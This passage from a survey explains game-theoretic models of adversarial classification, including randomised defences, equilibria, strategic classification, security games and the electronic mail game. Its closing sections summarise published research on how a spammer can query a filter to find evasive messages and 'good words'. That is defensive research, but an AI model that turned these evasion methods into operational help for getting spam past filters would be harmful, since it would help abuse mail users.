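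This is the same kind of cycle as in the small spam game, and the remedy is again to randomise. Pinot and colleagues start from any fixed classifier, find the best attack on it, and train a second classifier on the attacked data. The learner uses the first with probability α and the second otherwise. An alteration that fools one tends to fail against the other. In their drawn example, the attacker could get 8 points misclassified before adversarial training and 7 after it. If the learner instead uses each classifier half the time, 6 of the original 8 attacks work only half the time and 3 new attacks also work half the time, so an average of 8 − 3 + 1.5 = 6.5 points are misclassified.

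They proved that a suitable α always improves on the original classifier in the game with prices. On CIFAR-10, their mixture labelled 55% of attacked images correctly, against 42% for adversarial training alone. However, *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2023) notes that such mixtures have since turned out to be more vulnerable than first claimed.

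### When the order of play stops mattering

Pinot and colleagues left open whether an equilibrium exists once both players randomise. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) answers this question and includes an example small enough to check by hand. Half of all inputs are negative and sit at 0 on a line. The other half are positive, split equally between −1 and 1. The attacker can move any point by 1. The learner has two classifiers, one that labels everything left of −½ positive and one that labels everything right of ½ positive.

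Against either classifier alone, the attacker can cause an error on every input by moving the negative points into the positive region and the positive points to 0. If the learner tosses a coin to choose between the two classifiers, the attacker has to send the negative points left or right without knowing which is in use. She guesses wrong half the time, so the error rate falls to 75%. If she always sent them right, the learner could always use the left-hand classifier and reduce the error rate to 50%. She therefore tosses a coin too, and neither player can then gain by changing strategy.

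In the general proof, the attacker can randomize where it moves each point, and the learner can randomize which classifier it uses. The expected loss is then linear in each player's probabilities, and any mixture of two permitted attacks is also permitted. Under some technical conditions, these properties imply a minimax theorem, meaning that the lowest loss the learner can guarantee by moving first equals the highest loss the attacker can guarantee by moving first. There are therefore pairs of strategies arbitrarily close to an equilibrium. An exact equilibrium requires further conditions, but one always exists when the learner mixes a finite list of networks.

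Brückner and Scheffer moved from the Nash to the Stackelberg solution because a spammer may see the filter before responding. In this game, seeing the filter first does not change the learner's guarantee, as long as the spammer sees only the probabilities the learner uses to randomize and not the outcome of the random draw.

### When randomising helps at all

The coin toss looks good in that example only because the learner's two classifiers are so bad. A learner that labelled everything negative would have an error rate of 50% without randomising, whatever the attacker did, because it would misclassify only the positive examples, which are half of the data.

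*On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) proves that, with two classes, some deterministic classifier always does at least as well under attack as a given random mixture. The mixture gives each input some probability of a positive label. The learner can instead fix a threshold and label an input positive whenever its probability is above it. The mixture's error rate under attack is never lower than the average over all thresholds, and the best threshold is at least as good as that average. In the example, thresholds below ½ give 100% error, and the rest label everything negative and give 50%, which averages to the mixture's 75%.

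Randomising can still help a learner that has only a limited set of classifiers to choose from, such as linear ones. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues found the exact condition:

error of the mixture = average error of its members − average gap

The gap at an input is the share of classifiers the attacker could fool if she could choose a separate change for each, minus the largest share she can fool with a single change. At input 0 in the example, the gap is 1 − ½ = ½. Half the inputs are at 0, so the mixture's error rate under attack is 25 points lower than its members' 100%. A mixture beats its best member when the average gap is larger than the difference between the members' average error rate under attack and the best member's.

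Spam filtering has two classes, so a provider could replace any random mixture of filters with a fixed weighted vote if the attacker can alter messages up to a fixed limit without penalty. This doesn't contradict Pinot and colleagues, whose attacker is penalized for attacking. In their version with a penalty for each point attacked, the second classifier has so little weight that fooling it alone doesn't gain the attacker enough to offset the penalty. Without a penalty, no attack leaves the attacker worse off, so the learner loses that advantage.

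With three or more classes, randomising can help even a learner that is free to use any classifier. In *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) placed five inputs of five different classes in a ring, where the attacker can make any input coincide with either neighbour. A fixed classifier can protect at most two of the five, so its error rate is at least 3/5, while a random one can protect each input half the time and reduce the error rate to 1/2. With enough classes, the advantage can get arbitrarily close to 50 percentage points. Their theorem identifies the patterns of overlap that the data must contain for randomising to help, but computing the size of the advantage is computationally hard in general.

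### Retraining that never settles

An equilibrium is of little use to a learner that cannot find it. One natural way to search for one is for the learner and the attacker to take turns responding to each other, much as a provider retrains its filter on last month's spam. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, analysed this process for a linear classifier, for which they could calculate each response exactly. In their model, each feature has an average of μ in one class and −μ in the other, and features are independent within a class. They call a feature non-robust if the size of μ is at most ε, because the attacker can then cancel or reverse the difference between the classes.

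A feature might average 0.01 in the positive class and −0.01 in the negative class, while the attacker can shift it by up to 0.02. The learner gives it a positive weight. The attacker then shifts it by 0.02 against the true label, so its average becomes −0.01 for positive inputs and 0.01 for negative ones. The learner retrains and gives it a negative weight, the attacker shifts it the other way, and the weight changes sign again. Balcan and colleagues proved that a non-robust feature never keeps a weight of the same sign from one round to the next. If there are enough such features and the regularisation is strong enough, the classifier never settles. Dalvi and colleagues had seen a similar cycle in their simulation.

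At the equilibrium, the attacker shifts this feature by only 0.01, half of what she is allowed. The feature's average is then zero in both classes, so the learner gives it no weight and the attacker has no reason to shift it differently. Every equilibrium has the same classifier. In the Nash prediction game, uniqueness required strong penalties on both players, but here it follows largely from the game being zero-sum. If there were two equilibria, both classifiers would have to be best responses to the same attack, and they would be identical because the learner's regularised loss has only one minimum.

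For a linear classifier, the learner can go straight to this solution. The worst attack costs every input ε Σ|wⱼ| points, where the wⱼ are the weights, so the learner minimises

the average of max(0, 1 − y w·x + ε Σ|wⱼ|) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

where λ sets the strength of the regularisation. This is a Stackelberg calculation, whereas alternating training prepares for the attacker's reply to the previous classifier.

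Balcan and colleagues compared the two methods on artificial data with one robust feature, correct 70% of the time, and about 2,000 non-robust ones. Alternating training gave 100% accuracy on unaltered data and 0% under attack. The direct method gave 70% in both cases. On images of handwritten zeros and ones, with a budget of 64/255, the direct method reached about 80% accuracy under attack after ten rounds and alternating training about 20%.

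Each of those rounds used five gradient steps, which are small adjustments in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. With one step per round, the two methods did about equally well. The theorem is therefore a reason not to refit completely to the latest attack, but it applies less directly to the small steps of ordinary adversarial training. Deep networks also have no simple formula for the worst attack.

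Small steps can also fail to converge. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives an example in which one player chooses x to make xy small and the other chooses y to make it large. The equilibrium is at zero, but gradient steps circle around it. *Solving Neural Min-Max Games* (Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2025) proves that alternating gradient steps do reach an equilibrium in a broad class of zero-sum games between two-layer networks, if the networks are wide enough and start from suitable weights. The proof does not extend to deeper networks.

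### The trouble with a smooth substitute

Classification error stays at 0 or 1 until the predicted label changes, so gradient methods have no slope to follow. Programs therefore give both players a smooth substitute, usually cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives the right class. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, argue that this is sound for the learner but not for the attacker. The substitute, rescaled if necessary, is an upper bound on the error, so the learner limits the error by lowering the bound, but the attacker can raise the bound without raising the error.

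An attacker who maximises cross-entropy can miss a change that would cause a wrong label. With ten classes, suppose one change to the input gives the right class a probability of 0.11 and every other class 0.10 or less. The cross-entropy is high, about 2.2, but the label is still right. Another change gives the right class 0.49 and a wrong class 0.51. The cross-entropy is only about 0.7, but the label is wrong. The attacker picks the first change and fails. A network trained against this attacker is trained on the wrong attacks, so the guarantee of the minimax formula no longer applies to it.

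Robey and colleagues fix this by giving the players different objectives. The attacker maximises the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the right one, which is positive exactly when the classifier mislabels the input. The learner still minimises cross-entropy on the attacker's inputs. The game is now non-zero-sum only in a technical sense, since both players still care only about errors.

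On CIFAR-10, the new method did not improve peak performance. Under one strong attack, the best network from standard adversarial training scored 44.4% and the best from the new method scored 44.3%. But the new method's performance was more stable during training. Under a simpler attack, the standard network fell from 46.7% at its best to 39.9% by the end of training, while the new one fell only from 45.7% to 45.4%.

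The objection about the attacker mostly doesn't apply to spam filters. A spam filter has only two classes, so it mislabels a message when it gives the correct class a probability below one half. The change that lowers this probability most will therefore cause an error if any change can. This holds only when the attacker can make changes without penalty, and the Nash prediction game penalizes them.

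*Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) states that, for a family of substitute losses, minimising the substitute under attack reliably minimises the error under attack if and only if the best robust classifier is essentially unique. So even with two classes, if two substantially different classifiers are tied for best, a learner can minimise the substitute loss and still not get the lowest error.

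### A distance in place of a price list

These models assume that the attacker wants errors of any kind and sees everything about the classifier except the outcomes of its random choices. Meunier and colleagues set the attacker's cost of changing an input to zero up to distance ε and to infinity beyond it. Both players know ε.

Limiting the attacker to changes within a distance ε is simpler because one number replaces a penalty for each word changed and a value for each message delivered. It is also cautious, because if the learner finds the minimax classifier, its average error rate won't exceed the minimax value against any attacker who stays within ε, whatever her goals and however badly she plays. Pinot and colleagues add that people won't notice a change to an image if the distance is small enough.

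But they also call it "highly unrealistic" that an attacker could alter every image a self-driving car's camera might receive. None of the papers here that set a budget took it from a record of a real attack. Robey and colleagues use 8/255 because it is standard, and Gnecco Heredia and colleagues describe ε only as "chosen empirically".

The choice of budget greatly affects the results. In the experiment with handwritten digits, the direct method's accuracy under attack was about 50% with a budget of 96/255 and zero with 128/255. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (2026) gives an example with three classes that the attacker has barely enough budget to make coincide. The lowest possible error rate there is 2/3, but it drops to 1/3 if one class moves even slightly out of reach of the others.

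A distance budget suits spam worse than images. A spammer can rewrite the whole message if the new version still sells, so she isn't limited to small changes, yet changing one character in a link can make the message worthless. The budget also applies to legitimate inputs, which amounts to assuming that someone rewrites people's private mail to get it blocked. A filter designed to withstand all these changes discards useful evidence. In the artificial data of Balcan and colleagues, ignoring the non-robust features lowered accuracy by 30 percentage points when nobody attacked. As in the minimax version of the small spam game, no filter can make this attacker give up.

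Some models include the costs of attacking or defending. *When Should You Defend Your Classifier* (2021) assigns a cost to each, and for some values of these costs the attacker randomises over whether to attack and the defender over whether to defend. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) replaces the attacker's fixed budget with a general cost of moving an input, and proves the minimax equality for any number of classes. It keeps the game zero-sum by counting the attacker's cost as a gain for the learner, but a mail provider receives no such gain.

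## How far the answer depends on assumed costs and common knowledge

The Stackelberg game with a linear attacker is simple enough to show how a wrong guess about the spammer affects a filter. The spammer lowers every score by κ = ‖w‖²/ρ_A, where ρ_A measures how hard it is for her to alter mail. The provider responds by training the filter with a margin of 1 + κ for spam and 1 − κ for legitimate mail. Suppose ‖w‖² = 4 and the provider guesses that ρ_A = 8. It then expects scores to fall by 0.5, so it trains the filter to give spam at least 1.5 and legitimate mail at most −0.5.

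If ρ_A is really 2, the attack lowers spam scores by 2, so a spam message that started at 1.5 ends at −0.5 and gets through. If nobody attacks, the filter still blocks the spam, but legitimate mail has a margin of only 0.5, half of what an ordinary support vector machine would give it. The table repeats the calculation for other guesses. It keeps the squared weights at 4, although a real learner would change them too, and assumes that legitimate senders don't alter their mail.

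| Provider's guess for ρ_A | Lowest spam score in training | Highest legitimate score | That spam if ρ_A is really 8 | That spam if ρ_A is really 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1 | −1 | 0.5 | −1, delivered |
| 8 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5, delivered |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 1.5 | 0, on the threshold |
| 2 | 3 | 1, blocked | 2.5 | 1 |

The two margins always add up to 2, and the guess only affects how that total is divided. The ordinary filter in the first row already withstands the attack that the guess of 8 was meant to counter. That guess changes the outcome only if the true value lies between about 2.7 and 4. The filter in the last row will block good mail even if its guess is exactly right, because the model assumes that honest senders will also lower their scores by 2.

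Nobody can look up ρ_A, but a provider can check how much a given value implies spammers will change their messages. When Brückner and Scheffer ran the logarithmic-loss version on real mail, a ρ_A of 4 led to about 32 added or deleted words per spam message, a value of 64 led to about 16, and a value of 1,024 led to fewer than two. They tuned the regularisation parameters of their filters by cross-validation, training repeatedly on part of the old mail and testing on the rest, so the chosen values are weak evidence of how spammers will react to a new filter.

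### What a small error in the costs can do

Gaming does little harm to a learner that knows the costs exactly. The linear attacker was harmless once the provider moved its threshold by the right amount. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2023), in *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, report that for costs based on distance, perfect foresight cancels the effect of gaming entirely. They therefore studied a learner that must commit to one classifier without knowing the costs.

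The setting is strategic classification, in which people change their features to get a better decision, such as a loan. Acceptance is worth u to each person. The cost of a change grows with its size and depends on its direction, as set by a matrix Σ. People change their features only if the change gets them accepted and costs less than u.

An invented example shows how much damage a small error in these assumptions can do. A bank believes that applicants can raise their scores by up to 1. Half of them are creditworthy and start at 0, and the other half are not and start at −0.05. With a cutoff of 1, the first group just reaches it and the second stops at 0.95, so the bank makes no mistakes. But half its decisions are wrong if the true limit is 0.97, because nobody gets a loan, or if it is 1.06, because everybody does.

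Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld proved that for any two different cost matrices, however close together, there is some set of data on which a classifier that is perfect under one can do no better than random guessing under the other. But they constructed the data to fit the particular error in the costs, and a provider's mail need not look like that.

They also worked out a tamer case, with two equally common classes that form bell-shaped clouds. Let m be the distance from each cloud's centre to the midpoint, σ the spread, and ε the error in how far the learner expects people to move. The extra error rate is

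Φ(m/σ) − ½ [Φ((m − ε)/σ) + Φ((m + ε)/σ)]

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If m is 3σ, an ε of σ costs about 1 percentage point of accuracy, an ε of 3σ costs 25, and an ε of 6σ costs nearly 50. So accuracy falls slowly at first.

A small error in an assumed cost can produce a large ε. If acceptance is worth 1 and each unit of change costs 0.01, people can change by up to 100 units before the cost exceeds the benefit. At 0.02 per unit, the limit is 50. The same error of 0.01 hardly matters when the cost is around 1. Errors in many directions also add up, and in Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld's examples the extra error rate approaches one half as the number of features grows. Brückner and Scheffer's email collections had between 200,000 and 600,000 features, and a spammer can add most words at almost no cost.

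Deliberately overestimating the attacker doesn't solve the problem. In the example, a bank that assumes a reach of 1.2 to be safe sets its cutoff at 1.2 and rejects every creditworthy applicant. The last row of the table shows the equivalent case for spam.

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld's remedy is to give each cost a range and choose the classifier whose worst case over those ranges is least bad. A Bayesian game would instead assign probabilities to the costs. The cost matrix affects a linear classifier only through one number, the most that anyone can add to a score, so the program only has to search along a single line for the worst cost. The guarantee covers any true cost within the ranges, even one that changes over time. But someone still has to supply the ranges, and wide ones make the classifier guard against attackers who may not exist.

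A leader can occasionally do better with a wrong belief than with the right one. Salinas-Rodriguez, Rogers and Li (2025), in *When the Correct Model Fails*, proved this for games with many moves in which the leader revises its belief partway through. The best plan for the whole game may accept early losses in return for later gains, and the revision can forfeit those gains. The paper's simulations involve vehicles avoiding collisions. A provider that sets its filter once has no later moves, so knowing the true costs can only help.

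### Attackers who respond imperfectly

The models discussed so far assume that everyone knows the classifier. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) instead let people infer it from examples, such as the decisions their friends received. Ghalme and colleagues define the "price of opacity" as the accuracy that the learner loses by keeping its classifier secret.

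In one of their experiments, scores form a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, everyone at 0 or above is qualified, and people will raise their scores by up to 2 to get accepted. The right cutoff is 2, which only the qualified can reach. If applicants believe the cutoff is 1.9, everyone who starts between 0 and 1.9 raises their score only to 1.9. The learner then rejects about 48% of the population, all of them qualified, even though the two cutoffs classify only 0.6% of the original scores differently. If applicants believe the cutoff is 2.1, only the 4% who start between 0 and 0.1 give up, and the other qualified applicants are accepted because they end up above 2.

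In the experiment, the price of opacity was about 50 percentage points when each person had seen only a few examples, and it levelled off at about 30 after roughly a hundred examples. On 20,222 loan applications from the lending site Prosper, it fell from about 9 points to about 4 as the number of examples rose to 4,096.

The same result is mostly good for spam filtering. Ghalme and colleagues proved that, compared with full knowledge, a mistaken idea of the classifier can only turn acceptances into rejections. In lending, many of the people rejected this way deserved the loan, but a sender who tries to get past a spam filter and narrowly fails is usually a spammer. Hiding the filter then reduces its errors, so the "price of opacity" is negative, which they note can happen. The provider still loses if it set its threshold for a spammer with full knowledge of the filter, because it blocks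 good mail to stop moves that a less informed spammer can't work out.

People also respond imperfectly to rules they know. If everyone responded perfectly, everyone who moved would land exactly on the cutoff, leaving a spike there and a gap just below. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, looked for such spikes in earlier studies. American credit scores from 2003 ran smoothly through 620, a common cutoff for cheaper loans. Yelp restaurant ratings showed no significant jump at the points where the site rounds to the next half star. Scores in New York's high school exams did jump at the pass mark, but only while teachers could raise their own students' scores past it, and the jump disappeared after grading reforms in 2012. The teachers knew the rule and controlled the score directly. A spammer with her own copy of the filter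 is in much the same position, while one who only notices which campaigns sell is closer to the students.

Imperfect responses also affect retraining. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey, notes that when everyone responds perfectly, retraining settles on a stable classifier under natural conditions on the costs, but that no stable classifier exists if any fraction of people, however small, don't respond. An example with a single score shows why the learner always has a reason to move the cutoff. Suppose people with higher initial scores are more likely to be qualified. If most of the people just below the cutoff who never respond are qualified, the learner should lower the cutoff. If most of them are unqualified, so are most of the people who climbed to the cutoff from further down, and the learner should raise it slightly to exclude them.

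Jagadeesan and colleagues also object that assuming perfect response leads the learner to a rule with a high social burden, their term for the cost to qualified people of getting accepted. Under a mild condition, this burden is the highest among all models in which nobody incurs a cost greater than the value of acceptance. They propose instead that each person responds perfectly to a slightly wrong version of the classifier. Stable classifiers then exist again, and the best cutoff is less strict. They list Dalvi and colleagues (2004) and Brückner and Scheffer (2011) among the works that assume perfect response, which suggests that the filters in those works are stricter than real spammers require.

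### Committing first or moving together

Brückner and colleagues required a unique equilibrium because, when there are several, players who aim at different ones can both do arbitrarily badly. A provider and an honest sender can run into this problem too. Suppose a company can mark its newsletters in either of two ways, and a provider can check for only one of the marks. Both do well if they choose the same mark, so there are two equilibria. If they choose different marks, the newsletters end up in the spam folder. The problem goes away if the provider announces which mark it checks before the company chooses.

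Committing first can also change what the best strategy is. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, give a small example, in which the defender chooses a row and receives the first number in each cell:

| | Attacker plays c | Attacker plays d |
|---|---|---|
| Defender plays a | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Defender plays b | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If the defender and attacker move at the same time, row a is better for the defender whatever the attacker does, so the attacker plays c and the defender gets 1. If the defender publicly commits to choosing a row by coin toss, c and d are equally good for the attacker, and the defender gets 2.5 on average when the attacker plays d.

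A defender who doesn't know whether the attacker is watching doesn't know whether to play a Nash or a Stackelberg strategy. Korzhyk and colleagues found that the same strategy is often both in security games, in which a defender spreads a few guards over many targets and the attacker picks one. Los Angeles airport and the US air marshals have used systems built on such games. Guarding a target always helps the defender and hurts the attacker, though not by equal amounts. The Nash equilibria of these games are interchangeable, so the defender can't pick the wrong one. If a guard who can cover a group of targets can also cover any part of that group, every Stackelberg strategy is also a Nash strategy.

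The proof rescales the attacker's probabilities to turn the game into a zero-sum one with the same equilibrium strategies for the defender. These strategies make the attacker's best target as unattractive as possible. With flexible guards, a defender who commits first can do no better with any other strategy.

The Stackelberg strategy can differ from any Nash strategy when the attacker can hit several targets at once. Korzhyk and colleagues give an example with three targets, one guard and two simultaneous attacks. The defender loses 11 if the first target is attacked unguarded and 10 if it is attacked guarded. For each of the other targets, the loss is 3 if unguarded and nothing if guarded. If the attacker is watching, the defender should guard the first target two-thirds of the time, which steers both attacks to the others. If she isn't watching, the guard deters nobody and reduces the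 loss at the first target by only 1, so the defender should never guard it. Korzhyk and colleagues also generated 1,000 random games for each of many settings. With a single attack, the Stackelberg strategy was not a Nash strategy in under 6% of games, even when the guards were inflexible. With two or three attacks, this happened in a large number of games.

Spam looks more like the bad case because a spammer sends millions of messages at once and a stricter filter blocks good mail, whereas a guard in these models harms no passengers. The two solutions disagreed in the small spam game.

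### Ties among the attacker's best targets

In the coin-toss example, the defender got 2.5 only because the attacker, who was indifferent, chose the option that was better for the defender. The standard Stackelberg solution for security games always assumes that the attacker breaks ties this way. The usual justification is that the defender can shift its probabilities very slightly to make the attacker strictly prefer that option.

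Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Best Response*, show that this defence fails against an attacker who makes even occasional mistakes. They modelled a defender who places decoys on a computer network and an attacker who chooses target j with a probability proportional to exp(λUⱼ), where Uⱼ is what the target is worth to her. This is called quantal response. A high λ means that she nearly always picks a best target, but if several are tied she chooses evenly among them, and a very slight shift by the defender hardly changes her choice. They proved that the standard solution then overstates its own value by

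the defender's payoff from the best tied target − the average payoff over all tied targets.

Ties are common because an optimising defender keeps moving protection away from a target until the attacker is just about to prefer it. In one game with 16 computers, the standard solution left five targets tied and overstated its value by about half a point, where the expected loss was 77. When Rahman and colleagues scored the same vulnerabilities on an older severity scale, nine targets were tied, with losses between 63.1 and 91.7, and the overstatement was about 17 points.

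They optimised against the error-prone attacker instead. This did better than the standard solution in all 144 combinations of game, assumed λ and true λ that they tried, so the defender didn't need to know λ well. But in the first game the gains were only 0.03 to 0.49 points, and the new strategy did 0.12 to 0.24 points worse against attackers who usually or always picked the single target that the standard model predicted. All the networks were built from the same eight vulnerabilities.

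A tie between the attacker's best options matters only if those options affect the defender differently. They did in the small spam game, where a spammer who could only break even might send her message or stay out. Dritsoula and colleagues randomize the threshold so that many attacks are equally good for the attacker, but their game is equivalent to a zero-sum one, so those attacks are also equally bad for the defender. In Brückner and Scheffer's model, the learner assumes the worst of the attacker's tied replies, and the squared distance rules out ties anyway. This weakness is fairly easy to avoid in filters.

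### The electronic mail game

Strictly, the Nash prediction game requires common knowledge of both cost functions, meaning that each player knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) showed that players can behave completely differently if this chain stops, even after a great many levels.

Two players, Lizzi and Joanna, each choose A or B. A is the right action with probability 0.51, and B is right with probability 0.49. For illustration, let each player get 2 if both choose the right action and 0 if both choose the wrong one. If only one chooses B, she loses 4 and the other gets 1. So B is worth choosing only if it is right and the other player is likely to choose it too.

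Only Lizzi learns which situation they are in. If B is right, her computer automatically sends a message to Joanna's, which sends a confirmation, which Lizzi's computer confirms in turn, and so on. Each message has a small probability ε of going missing, and then the exchange stops. Each player sees how many messages her own computer has sent. The proof, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* sets out with these probabilities, goes up one message at a time:

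1. Lizzi's computer has sent nothing. She knows that A is right, and A is better for her whatever Joanna does.
2. Joanna's computer has sent nothing. Either A is right, which has probability 0.51, or B is right and the first message went missing, which has probability 0.49ε. The first is much more likely, and Lizzi then chooses A, so Joanna chooses A.
3. Lizzi's computer has sent one message and received no reply. She knows that B is right. Either her message went missing, with probability ε, or the reply did, with probability (1 − ε)ε. The first is slightly more likely, and Joanna then chooses A by step 2. Choosing B would lose Lizzi at least 1 on average, and choosing A can't lose her anything, so she chooses A.
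4. Joanna's computer has sent one message and received nothing more. Her confirmation is slightly more likely to have gone missing than Lizzi's answer to it, and in that case Lizzi chooses A by step 3. So Joanna chooses A as well.

The same argument works for any number of messages. If ε is one in a million, the computers will typically exchange hundreds of thousands of messages before one is lost. Both players then know that B is right, know that the other knows, and so on for a vast number of levels. They still both choose A and get nothing. If it were common knowledge that B was right, both choosing B would be an equilibrium that gives each player 2.

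The result depends heavily on how the players get the news. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* replaces the chain of confirmations with a mediator who informs both players in the same way. If messages fail rarely enough, the players can coordinate on the better action without a long chain of knowledge about what the other knows. The result also depends on players following every step of the proof and trusting each other to do the same. People who give up after three or four steps may well choose B.

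A provider that commits to a filter first mostly avoids the problem, because a spammer who can see the filter only has to find the cheapest way past it and needn't know what the provider knows about her. The spammer and the provider also aren't trying to match each other's choices. The company with the newsletters is trying to match the provider's, but a provider that publishes its rules for bulk senders tells everyone at once, much as the mediator does.

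The difficulty can return if the spammer sees the filter imperfectly. Korzhyk and colleagues recount that Bagwell questioned the value of commitment for this reason in 1995. If the spammer is certain which filter the provider will choose, she will dismiss any surprising observation as noise. The provider's choice then can't influence her, so the provider may as well choose as if both moved at the same time. Later work found that a leader who commits to a random mixture of strategies keeps its advantage. Korzhyk and colleagues suggest a model in which the attacker sees the defender's strategy with some probability. The model gives the Stackelberg solution when that probability is 1 and the Nash solution when it is 0, but in between the defender's best strategy may be neither.

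### What the first mover still has to know

Brückner and Scheffer argue that their Stackelberg filter assumes less than a Nash filter, which needs a unique equilibrium and an attacker who plays her equilibrium strategy. A Nash attacker must also know the defender's payoffs, an assumption Korzhyk and colleagues consider much harder to justify. If the attacker knows less about the filter than the Stackelberg model assumes, the model errs on the side of caution. Brückner and colleagues call full knowledge of the filter "usually a pessimistic approximation of reality", since providers don't publish complete descriptions of their defences.

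This deals well with the problems raised by the electronic mail game and by multiple equilibria, but it doesn't help the defender estimate costs. The provider in the table was playing the Stackelberg game, and a wrong value of ρ_A was enough to let the spam through. A Nash filter also depends on ρ_A, so changing the order of moves doesn't remove the need to estimate it.

A range for ρ_A is easier to justify than a single value, but its lower end matters most. If the provider is sure that ρ_A is between 4 and 8, scores will fall by at most 1, and an ordinary margin is just enough. If it knows only that ρ_A is between 2 and 8, scores may fall by 2, and guarding against that takes up the whole gap between the scores of spam and legitimate mail. Evidence that rules out the most agile spammers, those with the lowest ρ_A, therefore helps this provider more than a better estimate of the typical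 spammer's ρ_A.

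## How much an attacker can learn about a filter

A Stackelberg filter is designed on the assumption that the spammer knows all its weights. Providers keep these weights secret, but anyone can open a free mail account, send test messages to it and see which reach the inbox. Several theorems are about how close such testing brings a spammer to full knowledge of the filter.

### Counting test messages

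In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) called the perfect knowledge in the model of Dalvi and colleagues unrealistic. Their attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it delivers. She can then submit any message she likes and learn the verdict, which counts as one query. She also has an ideal message x*, the one that would sell best, and a cost for departing from it:

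a(x) = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢ*|

Here aᵢ is the cost of changing feature i by one unit. It might be high for the product's name and low for most other words. The attacker wants a delivered message whose cost is within some factor of the lowest possible, and she doesn't have to learn the whole filter to find one. Lowd and Meek count a type of filter as easy to evade if the number of queries she needs is at most polynomial in the number of features and the length of the numbers that describe the problem.

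Linear filters are easy to attack when features vary continuously. The attacker starts with a blocked message and changes one feature at a time to match a delivered one, until the verdict flips. The messages just before and after the flip differ in one feature, and by repeatedly halving that difference she gets a message almost exactly on the threshold. She then moves that feature back by one unit and measures how far she must change each other feature to flip the verdict again. A feature that needs a change of 1 unit has four times the weight of one that needs 4. She does best by changing only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost. Lowd and Meek proved that this method gets her as close to the minimum cost as she likes.

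Halving doesn't work on words that are either present or absent. Lowd and Meek proved that deciding whether a given word can ever change the verdict is NP-hard, even for someone who knows all the weights. A word with a tiny weight matters only in a message that is already very close to the threshold, and finding words whose weights add up to a precise total is a well-known hard problem.

If every change counts equally, the attacker can still get a message through with at most twice the minimum number of changes. She starts from the delivered message and lists its differences from her ideal spam. She undoes any difference that isn't needed to get past the filter, and replaces two differences with a single new one whenever the message still gets through. Suppose her spam is 6 points over the threshold and she has added six words that each lower the score by 1 point. Replacing two of them with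 a word that lowers it by 3 leaves a point to spare, so she can drop another word, which leaves four. Repeating this leaves two words that lower the score by 3 each. She can't get stuck above twice the minimum, because if fewer than half as many changes were enough, the best of those would lower the score by more than her two weakest combined, and she could still make the swap.

### What the queries buy

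Lowd and Meek tried this on a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter, which fits its weights directly to the task of separating spam from other mail. Both filters were linear and trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labelled. The simulated attacker could add or remove only ordinary English words. With a dictionary of 23,000 words, she typically changed 23 words to get past naive Bayes and used 261,000 queries. With only the 1,000 most common words, she changed 34 and used 25,000 queries. Getting past the maximum entropy filter took 10 to 12 changes. She never changed more than 50% more words than the minimum needed, although the theorem allows up to 100% more. These figures exclude the 16% of naive Bayes runs and 28% of maximum entropy runs in which she never found a pair of messages to start from.

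A spammer would rather have a list of words she can reuse. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek measured how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through the same kinds of filter.

| How she chooses the words | Words needed, naive Bayes | Queries | Words needed, maximum entropy | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From public texts | 112 | 0 | 149 | 0 |
| First good words she finds | 59 | 3,083 | 20 | 4,262 |
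| Best words she can find | 29 | 61,982 | 9 | 68,987 |

The attacker in the first row sends no test messages. She picks words that are common in news articles or newsgroups and rare in spam. Random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, probably because spammers had already overused them. The row overstates how well she would do, because it shows the best of four collections of text for each filter, and without feedback she wouldn't know which one to use. With the news articles, she needed 112 words against naive Bayes but 735 against maximum entropy.

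The number of queries worth sending depends on how much mail the filter protects. Lowd and Meek considered 100,000 queries reasonable for getting 10 million messages through, but thought that even 10,000 might be too many for a filter that protects 1,000 accounts. This supports Graham's preference for a separate filter for each user.

### Filters with curved boundaries

*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended the theory to filters whose blocked or accepted region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. Both regions are convex for a linear filter. If a filter instead accepts everything within a certain distance of typical mail, the accepted region is a ball, and only that region is convex.

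Suppose the blocked region is convex and the attacker's cost is the weighted sum above. The messages she can reach at cost C or less form a diamond around her ideal message, with two corners for each feature. If the filter blocks every corner, convexity means it also blocks everything between them, so any message that gets through has a cost above C. If it delivers one of the corners, she can get through at cost C. With 1,000 features, checking one value of C takes at most 2,000 queries. If she knows the minimum cost is between 1 and 1,000, seven of these checks narrow it down to within 10%, using at most 14,000 queries.

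The attacker learns very little about the rest of the boundary this way, but she doesn't need to know it to evade the filter. The number of queries needed to map a general convex region grows exponentially with the number of features. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) likewise concludes, from both theory and practice, that copying a model seems harder than evading it.

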